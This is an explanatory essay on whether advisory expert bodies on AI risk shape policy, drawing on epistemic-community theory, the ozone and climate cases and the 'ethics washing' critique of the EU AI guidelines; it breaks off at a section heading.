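# What expert consensus on AI risk changes when the experts cannot decide anything

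## Expert bodies without decision power, and how to tell whether they matter

An expert body is a group that a government or organisation picks for its knowledge, and that publishes findings, advice or standards but cannot make legally binding decisions. Since the late 2010s, governments, international organisations and researchers have set up many of them to address the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and companies can ignore their reports without breaking any law, but some of the experts' phrases have appeared in legislation. It is hard to tell how much influence the experts had, because the people who read their advice also hear from companies, voters, allies and rivals, some of whom want the same things the experts recommend.

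### Four kinds of body

A scientific panel reviews existing research and reports on the state of knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) does this for the most capable general-purpose AI systems, with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations.

A commissioned advisory group works for one government or institution, which chooses the question the group answers. The European Commission, for example, appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI to advise on its AI strategy. The group wrote ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, then made 33 policy and investment recommendations, and finished its work in July 2020.

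A technical or governmental working group drafts a text for a larger conference of states to accept or reject. One such group, the Group of Governmental Experts, works under a UN treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and deals with lethal autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human intervention. At a September 2026 preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the group had spent all 30 days of its formal sessions over three years on agreeing a set of elements for a possible instrument. Despite the group's name, its delegates speak for their governments, so it is the furthest from independent expertise.

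A standards committee writes technical specifications that companies may choose to follow. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee for AI, SC 42, in which national standards bodies hold the votes.

### What they mean by consensus

All these bodies claim to work by consensus, and they mean quite different things by it.

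Under the weapons convention, a text passes by consensus, meaning only if no state objects. In November 2026, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, kept the 128 states parties from authorising treaty negotiations. Campaigners had counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. Instead, the conference gave the expert group two more years.

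Standards committees can reach consensus without unanimity. The ISO/IEC procedural directives (2026) define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, gives the same definition in its entry for *consensus* (2013), and both note that consensus need not imply unanimity. The committee's leadership judges whether an objector is important enough to count. It must hear sustained opposition and try in good faith to resolve it, but the objector has no veto. If the leadership is in doubt about whether there is consensus, a two-thirds vote can carry a revised draft forward. Later ballots pass if two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A standard can therefore be published as an international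 consensus even if a country votes against it at every stage.

Scientific panels may let one person decide what a report says when its advisers disagree. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition of the AI safety report. The Chair had to seek agreement among advisers nominated by governments. If that failed, the Chair decided, and advisers who still disagreed could have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or the governments behind it. Consensus in these reports is a synthesis based on the Chair's judgement of where the field stands. The organisers of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) used a looser form of consensus. They sent a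 draft to all conference participants and revised it over several rounds until it held what they regarded as points of broad agreement.

Commissioned groups fall in between. Members of the EU expert group endorsed the ethics guidelines as a whole but did not all agree with every statement in them.

These differences affect how much readers can infer from a text about what governments accept. When a body that requires unanimity produces a text, every participating government has at least tolerated it, including the least willing. A chair's synthesis can be sharper, but governments concede nothing by letting it appear.

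### Why many panels recommend nothing

Scientific panels on AI usually stop short of telling governments what to do. The UK's rules for the safety report forbade policy recommendations, and the 2026 edition makes no specific ones. The UN General Assembly set up its own 40-member scientific panel in August 2025 and asked it for an annual report that would be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" (*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). This approach predates AI panels, and the UK government named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as an inspiration for its principles for the safety report.

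Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the underlying problem in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments want assessments attuned to political realities, scientists need freedom from political influence to be believed, and a body that fails to balance the two loses its authority. Leaving out recommendations is one way to keep that balance, because governments that disagree about regulation can then all nominate people to the panel. Another reason to leave them out is that research can estimate how likely a harm is, but how much to give up to avoid it is a political choice.

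Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, disputes that a panel is neutral because it makes no recommendations. Salvaggio objects that the UN panel defined AI in a way that leaves out the people who design and train it, and predicts that policies based on the report will leave them out too. The general point seems right, since a panel that recommends nothing still chooses its scope and definitions. The prediction depends on policymakers adopting the panel's wording, which has to be shown case by case.

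Scientific panels avoid making recommendations more often than expert bodies in general do. The EU group existed to make recommendations. The weapons group made two recommendations, asking the states to endorse its text and to decide how the work should continue.

### What counts as influence

The most useful definitions come from research on the environment, where international panels have a longer history. Clark, Mitchell and Cash's 2006 chapter *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, which introduced a multi-year comparison of such panels, defines an assessment as a formal effort to assemble selected knowledge and make it public in a form meant to help decision makers. "Formal" means that an outsider can tell who took part, what they produced and who issued it. "Public" excludes private advice to a minister. Decision makers include companies, laboratories and civil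 society as well as governments. In what follows, "scientific assessment" means a review of existing knowledge that is formal and public in these senses.

Their first definition of influence was strict, requiring that an assessment lead governments and others to adopt policies and behaviour they would not otherwise have adopted. Applying it therefore means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the assessment.

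They then widened the definition. Earlier studies had shown that effects on a complicated problem tend to be indirect and slow, so looking only at policies and state behaviour would miss many of them. They therefore looked for changes across a whole "issue domain", the arena in which people with different beliefs and preferences deal with a shared concern. That includes who participates, what they believe and want, which institutions constrain them, how they frame the problem and what is on the agenda, along with policies and behaviour. In one case in the study, Susanne Moser found that projections of sea-level rise had little direct effect on coastal policy in Maine and Hawai'i, which would look close to a failure on the strict definition, but contributed to longer-term changes in how both states dealt with the issue.

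The wider definition makes it easier to wrongly credit a panel with changes that happened after it met. Agendas and beliefs often shift for reasons unrelated to experts, such as new technical solutions or a rise in public attention, and Clark and colleagues asked their case authors to separate those causes from the effect of the assessment.

### A scale of evidence

Claims that an expert body matters can be ranked by what it takes to prove them. The political scientists Jack Knott and Aaron Wildavsky proposed a ladder of research use with six rungs: transmission, cognition, reference, effort, influence and application. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, by Landry and colleagues, examined each rung separately for social science research and found the main barrier at the bottom, in getting research to users at all. A panel that governments have asked for mostly starts above that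 barrier and meets its difficulties later, so a scale for judging it can begin with what people do with the text.

1. Someone cites the text. A word search settles this. It proves little, because a minister may cite a report to justify a decision already made, or point to a forthcoming one as a reason to wait.

2. Someone adopts its words. A law or policy uses the experts' definition or categories. Proof requires comparing texts and ruling out a common ancestor. The UN panel's definition of AI, as Salvaggio notes, echoes earlier wording from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the EU's AI Act, so a future law that resembled it could have borrowed from any of the three.

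3. Someone adopts its proposals. Experts often recommend measures that others are already promoting, and a commissioned group may recommend what its commissioner had planned. Proof requires knowing what the adopters intended before the advice arrived.

4. Conduct changes. A company delays a release to run more tests, say, or a regulator inspects something it used to leave alone. Most of the evidence sits inside firms and agencies, and published plans are a weak substitute. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, documents describing how they plan to manage risks. That is good evidence of what the companies wrote.

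5. The change lasts. It survives a new government, a budget cut or a loss of public interest. Observing this takes years, during which other causes may come to hold the practice in place. The UN panel published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026, so on this step there is nothing yet to observe.

Each step takes more to establish than the one before: more documents, then knowledge of people's intentions, then records that outsiders seldom see, then time. Influence need not follow this order. Clark and colleagues concluded that the report was almost always the wrong thing to study, and that much of the influence came from the long process of argument among scientists, officials and others. Similarly, In den Bosch told delegates that the weapons group's value went well beyond its report and lay partly in the understanding they had built. An official who learned something on a panel may change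 an inspection routine without citing anything. A missing citation therefore does not prove that a panel had no effect, though it leaves the panel's supporters with little evidence that it did.

### Testing what would have happened anyway

Nobody can observe the world without the panel. There are four indirect checks on this counterfactual, none of them conclusive.

Timing is the easiest test to apply. Experts cannot have caused a measure that was in place before they began work. They may, however, have influenced one adopted before their report was published. Under the UK's rules, advisers nominated by governments commented on drafts of the safety report, so its ideas could reach a ministry before the public could read it.

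Earlier drafts of a law are better evidence. If a clause first appears in the draft written after the experts gave their advice, there are considerably fewer possible explanations for it, especially if it has an odd feature that only the experts had proposed.

Lawmakers also explain what influenced them, but their explanations deserve some suspicion. The European Commission describes its expert group's work as central to its approach to AI and says the group's seven requirements guided later legislation. That may well be true, but the Commission appointed the group and has good reason to present its own proposals as the result of expert advice. A lawmaker who admits to changing position because of a report is more convincing.

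Another method is to compare places that received the advice with places that did not, or that received it differently. In the environmental study, Liliana Andonova compared Polish and Bulgarian responses to assessments commissioned by the EU and the World Bank, and traced the difference to how the assessors had worked, from data collection to the final report. Acid rain assessments gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe over time, but Stacy VanDeveer attributed this largely to the changing political context and much less to changes in the assessments themselves. This method is harder to apply to AI because international reports reach every government at once and legislatures copy one another, so drafts will often have to supply most of the evidence.

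An invented case shows how the checks combine. In March a government publishes a bill that would require AI developers to report serious incidents within 30 days. In June an expert panel recommends a limit of 72 hours and says developers should report near misses too. The law that passes in October cites the panel, sets the limit at 72 hours and covers near misses. That autumn a neighbouring country with no panel passes a law that also sets a 72-hour limit but does not cover near misses. Both governments say they took the 72-hour limit from existing cybersecurity rules.

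The duty to report was already in the March bill, so the panel did not cause it. Parliament would probably have adopted the 72-hour limit without the panel. The near-miss clause looks like the panel's work, and a committee chair's statement that nobody had thought of it before June would strengthen the case. The evidence so far reaches the third step. If companies then file 40 near-miss reports in the first year but were already sending 35 of them to a regulator abroad, the panel can claim to have changed conduct in at most five cases. If parliament repeals the clause two years later and the reports stop, the change did not last.

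Scholars disagree about whether tests like these will generally show that expert bodies matter. Peter Haas, a political scientist, argued that networks of experts who share an understanding of a problem can change what governments want. Sceptics in international relations reply that states pursue power and their own interests, and use expert advice where it suits them. Clark and colleagues hold that a body's influence depends on how it is built and who receives its work, and above all on whether those people find the work relevant, scientifically sound and fair.

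## The view that shared expert knowledge changes what governments want

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expert networks, asked where governments' goals come from when officials do not understand the problem they face. Much writing on international relations assumes that governments already know their goals and then compete or bargain to achieve them. If some of those goals come from experts, a panel that cannot decide anything may still have a great deal of influence.

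### From uncertainty to common policy

The argument starts with uncertainty about the consequences of physical or social processes, such as what a spray-can propellant does to the ozone layer. Governments have rules of thumb for guessing a rival's intentions but none for working out these consequences. The problem is worse when the success of one country's policy depends on what other countries choose.

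Officials do not always notice how little they understand, and they often ask for help only when a crisis hits. A crisis also leaves leaders unsure who their allies are or which strategy will keep them in power, so they have less reason to stick to their old position. Sometimes experts cause the crisis themselves, when their findings reach the news.

The experts then interpret the problem by explaining causes and effects, pointing out links to other issues and ruling out options they think will fail. They may tell a government where its interest lies, or describe the problem in a way that lets officials work it out. For example, a coastal state that sees pollution as a local problem in its own harbours will want cleaner harbours. If marine scientists persuade it that currents bring in its neighbours' waste, it may start to want a treaty.

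Next, some of the experts take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, where their advice can become routine. Haas thought this step essential, since ideas "would be sterile without carriers". Finally, policies converge because members of the network give similar advice to several governments, and the governments they persuade press others to follow. This cooperation can outlast the balance of power that first made it possible.

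### Who belongs to an epistemic community

Haas called such a network an epistemic community. Its members are professionals with recognised expertise, often from several disciplines, who share four things:

1. Values that give them a reason to act.
2. Beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which policies would lead to which results.
3. Standards for judging whether a claim in their field is valid.
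4. A policy aim, meaning a set of problems to which they apply their skills in the belief that people will be better off.

Haas's definition of an epistemic community is narrow. Economists have a common training and body of knowledge, but the profession as a whole does not qualify because it has no shared policy aim, though Keynesian economists might. Interest groups have shared values and aims, but Haas expected them to keep lobbying even when the evidence turned against them. He held epistemic communities to the more demanding standard of withdrawing from the debate if their causal beliefs proved wrong.

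Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found 638 works that cited Haas's essay, but few that identified a community by the four shared beliefs in his definition. Most used "epistemic community" for any group of experts who give policy advice. The number of citations is therefore weak evidence for the theory, and the cases that Haas examined closely matter more.

### The Mediterranean Action Plan

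In the mid-1970s, eighteen countries around the Mediterranean agreed on a joint plan to control pollution, and in 1976 they adopted the Barcelona Convention to protect the sea. According to Haas's *Do regimes matter?* (1989), many policymakers from developing countries at first opposed negotiating with the industrial North, and felt more strongly about that than about pollution.

Haas argued that the plan changed governments by giving influence within them to a group of ecologically minded experts, who then steered them towards new objectives. Because the experts worked as a coalition across borders, national policies grew more alike, and the experts pressed for stronger and broader rules. Later agreements covered dumping at sea, oil spills and industrial discharge. Governments had mixed motives for signing up, and many of the experts' gains came after they had done so.

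Two rival explanations look weak in at least some of the countries. Pressure from France, the richest power in the region, does not easily explain Algeria's policy, because Algeria was becoming less dependent on French trade. France's share of Algerian imports fell from 32 to 23 percent, and its share of Algerian exports fell from 22 to 13.4 percent. Pressure from voters can hardly explain Israel's policy, since the country had only four small environmental groups.

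A third explanation, that local pollution persuaded Algerian officials, is harder to dismiss. Zinc killed shellfish at one Algerian port in 1975, pulp and paper waste killed fish at another in 1976, and people on the coast were alarmed. Officials might have come to support pollution control even without ecologists in the ministry. But local fish kills explain less well why they would adopt the same approach as countries across the Mediterranean.

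The effect on the sea itself is uncertain. Those running the plan published water-quality data by region to avoid embarrassing individual countries, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare governments that listened to the experts with those that did not. Haas later said that the pollution load had stayed roughly constant while the coastal population and economy grew enormously. That would be an achievement, but the estimate comes from the theory's author.

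### The ozone layer

Advocates of expert panels cite the ozone case most readily. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the hypothesis that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, release chlorine that destroys the ozone shielding the Earth from ultraviolet light. Few people outside the field noticed until they presented it at a large chemistry conference that September. The United States had banned CFC spray cans by October 1978, as NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion* recounts, but DuPont, the largest producer, refused to admit there was a problem. New uses then replaced the lost sales, and by 1984 CFC production was higher than before the ban.

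In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, a framework for cooperation that did not require anyone to cut production of ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later three British scientists reported large seasonal losses of ozone over Antarctica. In November 1986 the US State Department set out principles for a binding agreement, and in September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited production and consumption of the chemicals. By June 1990, 93 countries had agreed to ban them.

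Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) drew on more than 35 interviews and on files from the State Department and the UN Environment Programme. Haas concluded that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials had affected the timing and strictness of the rules on chlorofluorocarbons. They collected the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped write policy for both. They gained influence by persuading individuals and by taking control of decision-making channels. Most of all, they influenced the United States and DuPont, and this changed the circumstances in which every other government and company had to decide.

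The strongest evidence comes from inside the Reagan administration, where some officials opposed strict controls. *Do regimes matter?* notes that the experts' side prevailed only four months before the treaty's adoption, after a four-month policy review. Officials would have had much less to dispute if a treaty had plainly served American interests. Haas contrasted this with acid rain, where ecologists had no comparable access to decisions in Washington and the White House ignored a 1983 proposal for a bilateral treaty. The comparison holds the president constant, but it does not isolate the experts' role, since cleaning up coal-fired power stations affected different industries and involved different costs.

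Who counts as an expert is also a problem. A chart of the network as Haas described it, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, lists Molina, Rowland and scientists at NASA, but also two senior State Department officials. One of them, Richard Benedick, was the chief US negotiator. If the negotiator counts as a member of the community, then the community almost certainly influenced the negotiations. A cleaner test would be to find out whether Benedick already agreed with the scientists and, if he didn't, what changed his mind.

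Companies had their own reasons to accept a ban on CFCs. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) argues that corporations had a central role because the problem could be fixed with technology they controlled. Adil Najam, a scholar of environmental diplomacy, argues in *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, published by the Geneva science-diplomacy foundation GESDA, that regulation promised to protect the market leaders' position. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and faced growing competition from producers in countries such as Mexico and India, but it and the other market leaders could switch to substitutes faster than these rivals could.

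These accounts are fairly easy to reconcile. No company would have gained from replacing CFCs if chemists had not discovered that they were dangerous, so the science was necessary. Commercial advantage helps explain why the largest producer stopped resisting. Beyond the discovery itself, the expert network had roughly the effect Haas claimed, which was to make the treaty earlier and stricter than governments would otherwise have agreed to. That effect is substantial, but smaller than the popular story of scientists saving the ozone layer suggests.

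### Limits that Haas accepted

Haas thought that expert networks may shape the form of a policy, but that how far governments follow the experts' preferences "remains strongly conditioned by the distribution of power internationally". The ozone case fits this view. Many governments changed course after the United States and DuPont did, and an expert network that had won over only small countries would probably have achieved much less. Procedure could also matter. A rotating committee of three environment ministers drafted the European Community's position, and it could back stricter controls once Britain no longer had a seat.

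Disagreement among experts also limits their influence. Haas wrote that when the evidence is ambiguous and specialists split into factions, politicians tend to decide on political grounds. Politicians may also want advice only as cover for a decision or a delay, though Haas added that experts brought in for such reasons sometimes push policy further than their sponsors intended.

Agreement among experts does not always lead to cooperation. In negotiations over international commodity markets, new research persuaded governments that they would not gain from a joint arrangement, and the talks collapsed. The experts had been influential by Haas's own standard, but they would have been judged a failure if influence were measured by the number of treaties.

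Dunlop adds that Haas's cases show the most influence experts can have, and are a poor guide to what they usually achieve. Other studies found rival groups of experts. In South Africa, two groups gave incompatible accounts of AIDS and recommended radically different policies. European and American experts interpreted the same evidence on growth hormones differently, and each side's interpretation helped its government justify a separate policy.

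### The case for building consensus on AI

Bommasani (2025) applies similar reasoning to artificial intelligence in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. Bommasani argues that good policy needs rigorous evidence and general agreement among experts about what the evidence shows. Researchers produce plenty of evidence. Bommasani considers the international safety report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio the best available synthesis of it, but thinks the report mostly records existing agreement. Writing before the UN set up its scientific panel, Bommasani saw no established process for creating new agreement.

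Bommasani proposes giving that job to NeurIPS, a leading annual AI research conference that drew over 16,000 people in person in 2024. A standing working group would meet through the year and report at the conference. A special track would invite papers that survey expert opinion or explain why studies conflict. The main programme would include debates on contested questions, with surveys before and after the conference to measure how far researchers agree. Bommasani presents these as cheap trials that NeurIPS could drop if they did not work.

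Expert agreement might help on two suggested topics. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed which tests qualify. Lawmakers also decide which models to regulate by setting thresholds for the computing power used in training. Some researchers defend these thresholds, others consider them a poor guide to risk, and a third group would use them only alongside other measures. In both cases a government has already decided to act and needs experts to tell it how, a more modest role for them than changing what it wants.

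Bommasani expects two main objections, that policy is none of the conference's business and that AI researchers disagree too much. Bommasani replies to the second that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely before years of work on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change brought them closer. People who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to measure it. For example, many experts now accept that the danger of releasing a model openly should be judged by how much it adds to existing dangers, even though they disagree about how much it adds.

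Bommasani acknowledges that seeking consensus has a drawback. Climate reports have tended to favour numerical estimates of expected outcomes, because scientists can agree on those, and critics say this plays down extreme possibilities. AI experts disagree most about the extreme risks.

### Whether AI researchers fit the definition

AI researchers as a whole do not form an epistemic community. They lack shared causal beliefs. Bommasani describes some experts who expected AI to displace all human labour by 2027 and others who regarded it as an important but normal technology. They also disagree about standards of validity, as the dispute over tests shows. Haas suggested checking whether experts' models use the same key variables and equations. Ozone scientists could pass a version of that check. In 1987 the UN Environment Programme held a meeting to compare what different models predicted under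 different controls on CFCs. There is no obvious equivalent for the risk that people lose control of an AI system.

The NeurIPS proposal would fill only part of this gap. Bommasani deliberately excludes broad political questions, such as whether to regulate AI now. If the process worked, researchers would share more causal beliefs and standards of evidence, but not necessarily values or a policy aim. In Haas's terms, they would be a more united profession. Scientific panels that are not allowed to recommend policies also lack the shared policy aim that Haas thought made expert networks effective.

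Smaller groups come closer to sharing all four elements. Researchers who believe advanced AI could escape human control and want governments to require safety testing may share them all, and so may some of those who think such fears distract from harms already happening. If both groups qualify, governments can choose between them, as they did over growth hormones. American policy gives some reason to doubt that experts set its aims. At the first AI summit in 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of addressing the "full spectrum of AI risk". In Paris in 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety. The election between the two speeches is a simpler explanation for the change than any shift in expert opinion.

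Haas told GESDA that members of an epistemic community have their own aims, while experts appointed by governments tend to give the advice that policymakers want. Dunlop describes a committee of such appointees, which worked out the technical means for a European monetary union that political leaders already intended to create. Governments nominate many of the advisers to international AI panels, so Haas's theory supports those panels less than their supporters might hope.

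The Mediterranean case suggests how such a panel could still change what governments want. Countries joined the plan without sharing the ecologists' aims, and taking part gave the ecologists more influence at home. For AI, the relevant evidence would be that scientists gained authority in their own ministries or regulators by serving on a panel, and that their governments then made a policy change they had previously resisted.

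## The view that interests decide and expert advice follows

Haas assumed that governments often do not know what they want until experts help them work it out. Sceptics think that governments and companies usually know well enough, and that expert advice mostly changes how they defend a position. They make three independent arguments: governments use the findings that suit them, a long expert process can take the place of rules, and whoever appoints the experts limits what they can agree on.

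### Advice as justification

*The Compromise of Liberal Environmentalism* (Bernstein, 1997) summarises realists in international relations as taking states' interests as given and expecting the dominant states generally to get their way. A government with this view has good reason to distrust an international panel. Findings about a shared danger usually imply that somebody should pay, and it is hard to tell whether scientists from rival countries have slanted the findings so that their own countries avoid paying. The government therefore trusts its own experts, quotes outsiders when they support its position and asks for more research when they do not. Every speech at a negotiation might then mention the science even though no country has changed its position.

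Rietig (2014), in *'Neutral' experts?*, found some of this behaviour in UN climate talks between 2009 and 2011, drawing on 48 interviews with government representatives from 26 countries. One delegate from a very poor country wanted experts to say what science required, independently of what rich countries wanted. Politicians did not distinguish between information from experts and from interest groups, and used whatever supported their aims. Developing countries cited the climate panel's findings to demand deeper emissions cuts from rich countries, while rich countries cited the same findings to demand a treaty that also covered developing countries. Scientists who joined a national delegation had to defend its position even when they thought it inadequate.

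Civil servants, who gave 37 of the interviews, instead described using experts to understand technical questions such as carbon accounting. Several said that advice mattered most before their government had settled its position. A government that consults experts at that stage is doing more than seeking justification for a decision. Earlier research on domestic policy had predicted that delegations would use science against their opponents, but Rietig looked for this and found no examples. By 2011 negotiators widely accepted the goal of limiting warming to 2°C.

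The sample leans towards Europe, and officials have some reason to describe themselves as open to evidence. Even if that description is accurate, the 2°C goal left open who would have to cut emissions, which the blocs were fighting about. Experts seem to have had the most success with the part of the problem that required the least of individual governments.

### The climate panel's record

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives the sceptics their best evidence, because few expert bodies have had as much time or scientific agreement. In 1990 scientists working with the panel estimated that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by more than 60 percent to stabilise the climate. *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* (Grundmann 2002) points out that in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 the industrialised countries promised to cut greenhouse gases by only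 5 percent from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The United States then withdrew. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, but global emissions have risen well above their 1990 level.

Bernstein's account of the early years also gives scientists little influence over policy. A 1988 conference in Toronto recommended cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent by 2005, but negotiators never seriously considered it. Governments took control of the research and the policy discussion, and the panel's first report had little direct effect on the content of the climate convention they signed in 1992. Bernstein thinks scientists' influence on policy probably peaked in 1988, the year the panel was founded.

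Emissions are a demanding measure of a panel's influence, however, because they also depend on economic growth, fuel prices, technology and voters, which a scientific panel doesn't control. A panel could improve policy in dozens of countries, and emissions could still rise because their economies grew. Emissions can also fall for reasons unrelated to a panel's advice, which makes the panel look more influential than it was. Grundmann notes that by 2001 only Britain and Germany had made significant progress in cutting carbon dioxide, largely because Britain had shut mines and the East German economy had collapsed.

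The panel's defenders can add that emissions might have risen faster without it. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls the panel useless, but it isn't evidence that the panel worked. Better evidence comes from Bernstein, who found that scientists had prompted governments to respond to climate change before the public was worried about it. Scientists did influence the agenda, then, although much of that influence came before the panel existed. There is much less evidence that scientific agreement made governments willing to pay for large cuts.

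### Two challenges to Haas

Bernstein set out to test Haas's theory where it ought to do well. If it failed on environmental policy, which is technical and uncertain, it would be in trouble elsewhere. To pass, the theory had to meet several conditions:

- Agreed knowledge about causes was necessary for governments to act.
- The knowledge came from an identifiable network with its own values.
- The network chose its own members and was independent of governments, at least at first.
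- It pushed governments in a direction they might not otherwise have taken.
- No other factor explained the result.

Bernstein applied these conditions to the international principles that governments adopted between the Stockholm environment conference of 1972 and the Rio summit of 1992. At Stockholm, governments had leaned towards regulation and large transfers of money and technology to poor countries. By Rio, they had agreed that free trade and economic growth were compatible with protecting the environment, and they preferred market instruments to direct controls. These ideas came from economics rather than from ecologists, and most natural scientists regarded such questions as political. Bernstein concluded that the theory had failed a crucial test.

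Bernstein also rejected realist explanations based on power and material interests, partly because developing countries' positions on the environment had changed so much in twenty years. American opposition probably explains why the principle that environmental aid should come on top of existing aid never took hold, but it does not explain where the successful principles came from. Powerful states appear to have been better at blocking ideas than at supplying them, which leaves some room for experts whose proposals no powerful state strongly opposes. Bernstein also acknowledged that a theory about experts should do better at explaining a single treaty than two decades of changing principles, so the result does not refute Haas's narrower claim about ozone.

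Grundmann challenged that claim. Scientists produced their first joint international assessment of ozone in 1986, years after the first restrictions on spray cans. Before then, six organisations had issued separate assessments. Robert Watson, who led the effort to combine them, told Grundmann that industry had concentrated on the differences between them, which it could no longer do once there was a single report. Grundmann accepts that such reports gave controls scientific legitimacy, but finds it less clear that they drove the decision. He gives more weight to public concern and to a few outspoken scientists. One of them, Sherwood Rowland, demanded a ban on CFCs in spray cans when many colleagues considered him an extremist. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists still had no generally accepted explanation for the ozone hole.

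If that is right, the founders of the climate panel learned the wrong lesson from ozone. Grundmann suggests that by building a consensus they quietened the scientists who might have campaigned for cuts, and left industry-funded doubters to dominate the American debate. He calls this speculative, and his own newspaper counts give it mixed support. German papers paid more attention than American ones to most of the climate conferences. Around Kyoto, though, the *New York Times* ran 53 items on the greenhouse effect against 50 in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine*, and the US Senate still would not accept binding cuts, so press attention was evidently not enough. The argument also does little to help the realists, since it makes governments responsive to public opinion, which scientists can influence.

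How much the climate case proves depends on whether expert influence was easy or hard to achieve there. Bernstein calls it an easy case, because scientists were organised and governments needed technical help. Rietig calls climate the least likely area for expert influence, because the costs fall now, the benefits come later and any country can block an agreement. They describe different features of the same case. AI researchers agree on less than climate scientists do, which makes influence harder, and AI shares the costs and rivalries that made it hard for climate. An AI panel will therefore probably change governments' aims less than the climate panel did.

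### Ethics washing

Sceptics also make a substitution argument, that expert advice can do harm by letting governments and companies look busy while they put off rules. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of the 52 members of the EU's expert group. When the group's ethics guidelines appeared in April 2019, he published an article accusing industry of cultivating ethical debates to buy time, distract the public and prevent or delay regulation, which he called "ethics washing". Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group left out, quoted the article and agreed with it in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

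Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, explain how the tactic is supposed to work. A company gains from prolonging the debate because no law interferes with its business in the meantime. They cite a new AI ethics institute in Munich, paid for by Facebook, as an example. Metzinger told them that politicians sometimes put on the same kind of debate instead of regulating. The head of the Munich institute, Christoph Lütge, replied in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) that the institute had no obligation to Facebook and that outcomes mattered more than a company's motives. Judging by outcomes is sensible, since a company with cynical motives could still pay for useful research. But that test does not settle the matter in the institute's favour, because even a sincere ethics programme could delay a law.

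Metzinger called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject. But in extracts published as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he complained that the ethics debate served as decoration for an investment strategy. Two years later he told the German magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021) that Europe's basic idea was right, and that ethically trustworthy technology could be its selling point against American and Chinese rivals. He seems to have objected mainly that nothing enforceable backed the ethics.

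There is some evidence of delay. According to Klöver and Fanta, the group broke off its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared finishing the guidelines late, and it had not resumed that discussion when the guidelines came out the following April. But in February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper proposing compulsory checks on high-risk AI before sale, without waiting for the group's final results. Metzinger and another member, Mark Coeckelbergh, protested in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had ignored its experts and used the ethicists as a fig leaf. If the Commission went ahead without the group, the group can hardly have held it up for long, so the episode is better evidence that governments consult experts for show than that experts delay legislation.

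Substitution also implies that rules would have come without the guidelines. In the EU, rules came anyway when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its *Recital 27*, an explanatory paragraph that creates no duty, refers back to the expert group's seven principles. Access Now, a campaign group with a member on the expert group, had said in *Laying down the law on AI* that voluntary guidelines could only be a first step, and binding law did follow. The law might have come sooner or been stricter without the guidelines, but nobody has shown that it would have.

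In countries where no legislature was planning rules, voluntary guidelines had no legislation to delay. Metzinger's supporters could answer that guidelines are most useful to industry when they keep legislators from starting. *Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach to Ethical AI Governance in Europe* (2024) gives this suspicion some support. It cites a count of at least 84 voluntary ethics initiatives and describes advocates of self-regulation arguing that such codes made strict laws unnecessary. This shows that some advocates hoped the codes would prevent legislation. Showing that the codes did so would require something like a bill that ministers shelved because an ethics group was still working.

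Scholars who accept that ethics washing happens disagree about the remedy. Van Maanen (2022) argues in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* that part of the problem is the habit of writing lists of general principles, since a company can choose the list that restricts it least. Van Maanen wants ethicists to study particular technologies and the politics around them instead, and cites a controlled study in which ethical guidelines did not change how software engineers behaved. Paul Nemitz, an EU official, wants enforceable law wherever companies' interests conflict with the public's.

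Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns that the criticism has gone too far, and objects to the idea that people must choose between ethics and law. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, argues that criticism of AI can itself become a way to avoid responsibility for the values it embodies. Nemitz and Bietti disagree less than they seem to. Experts can help legislators decide what a law should protect, as long as nobody treats their advice as a replacement for the law.

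### Who picks the experts

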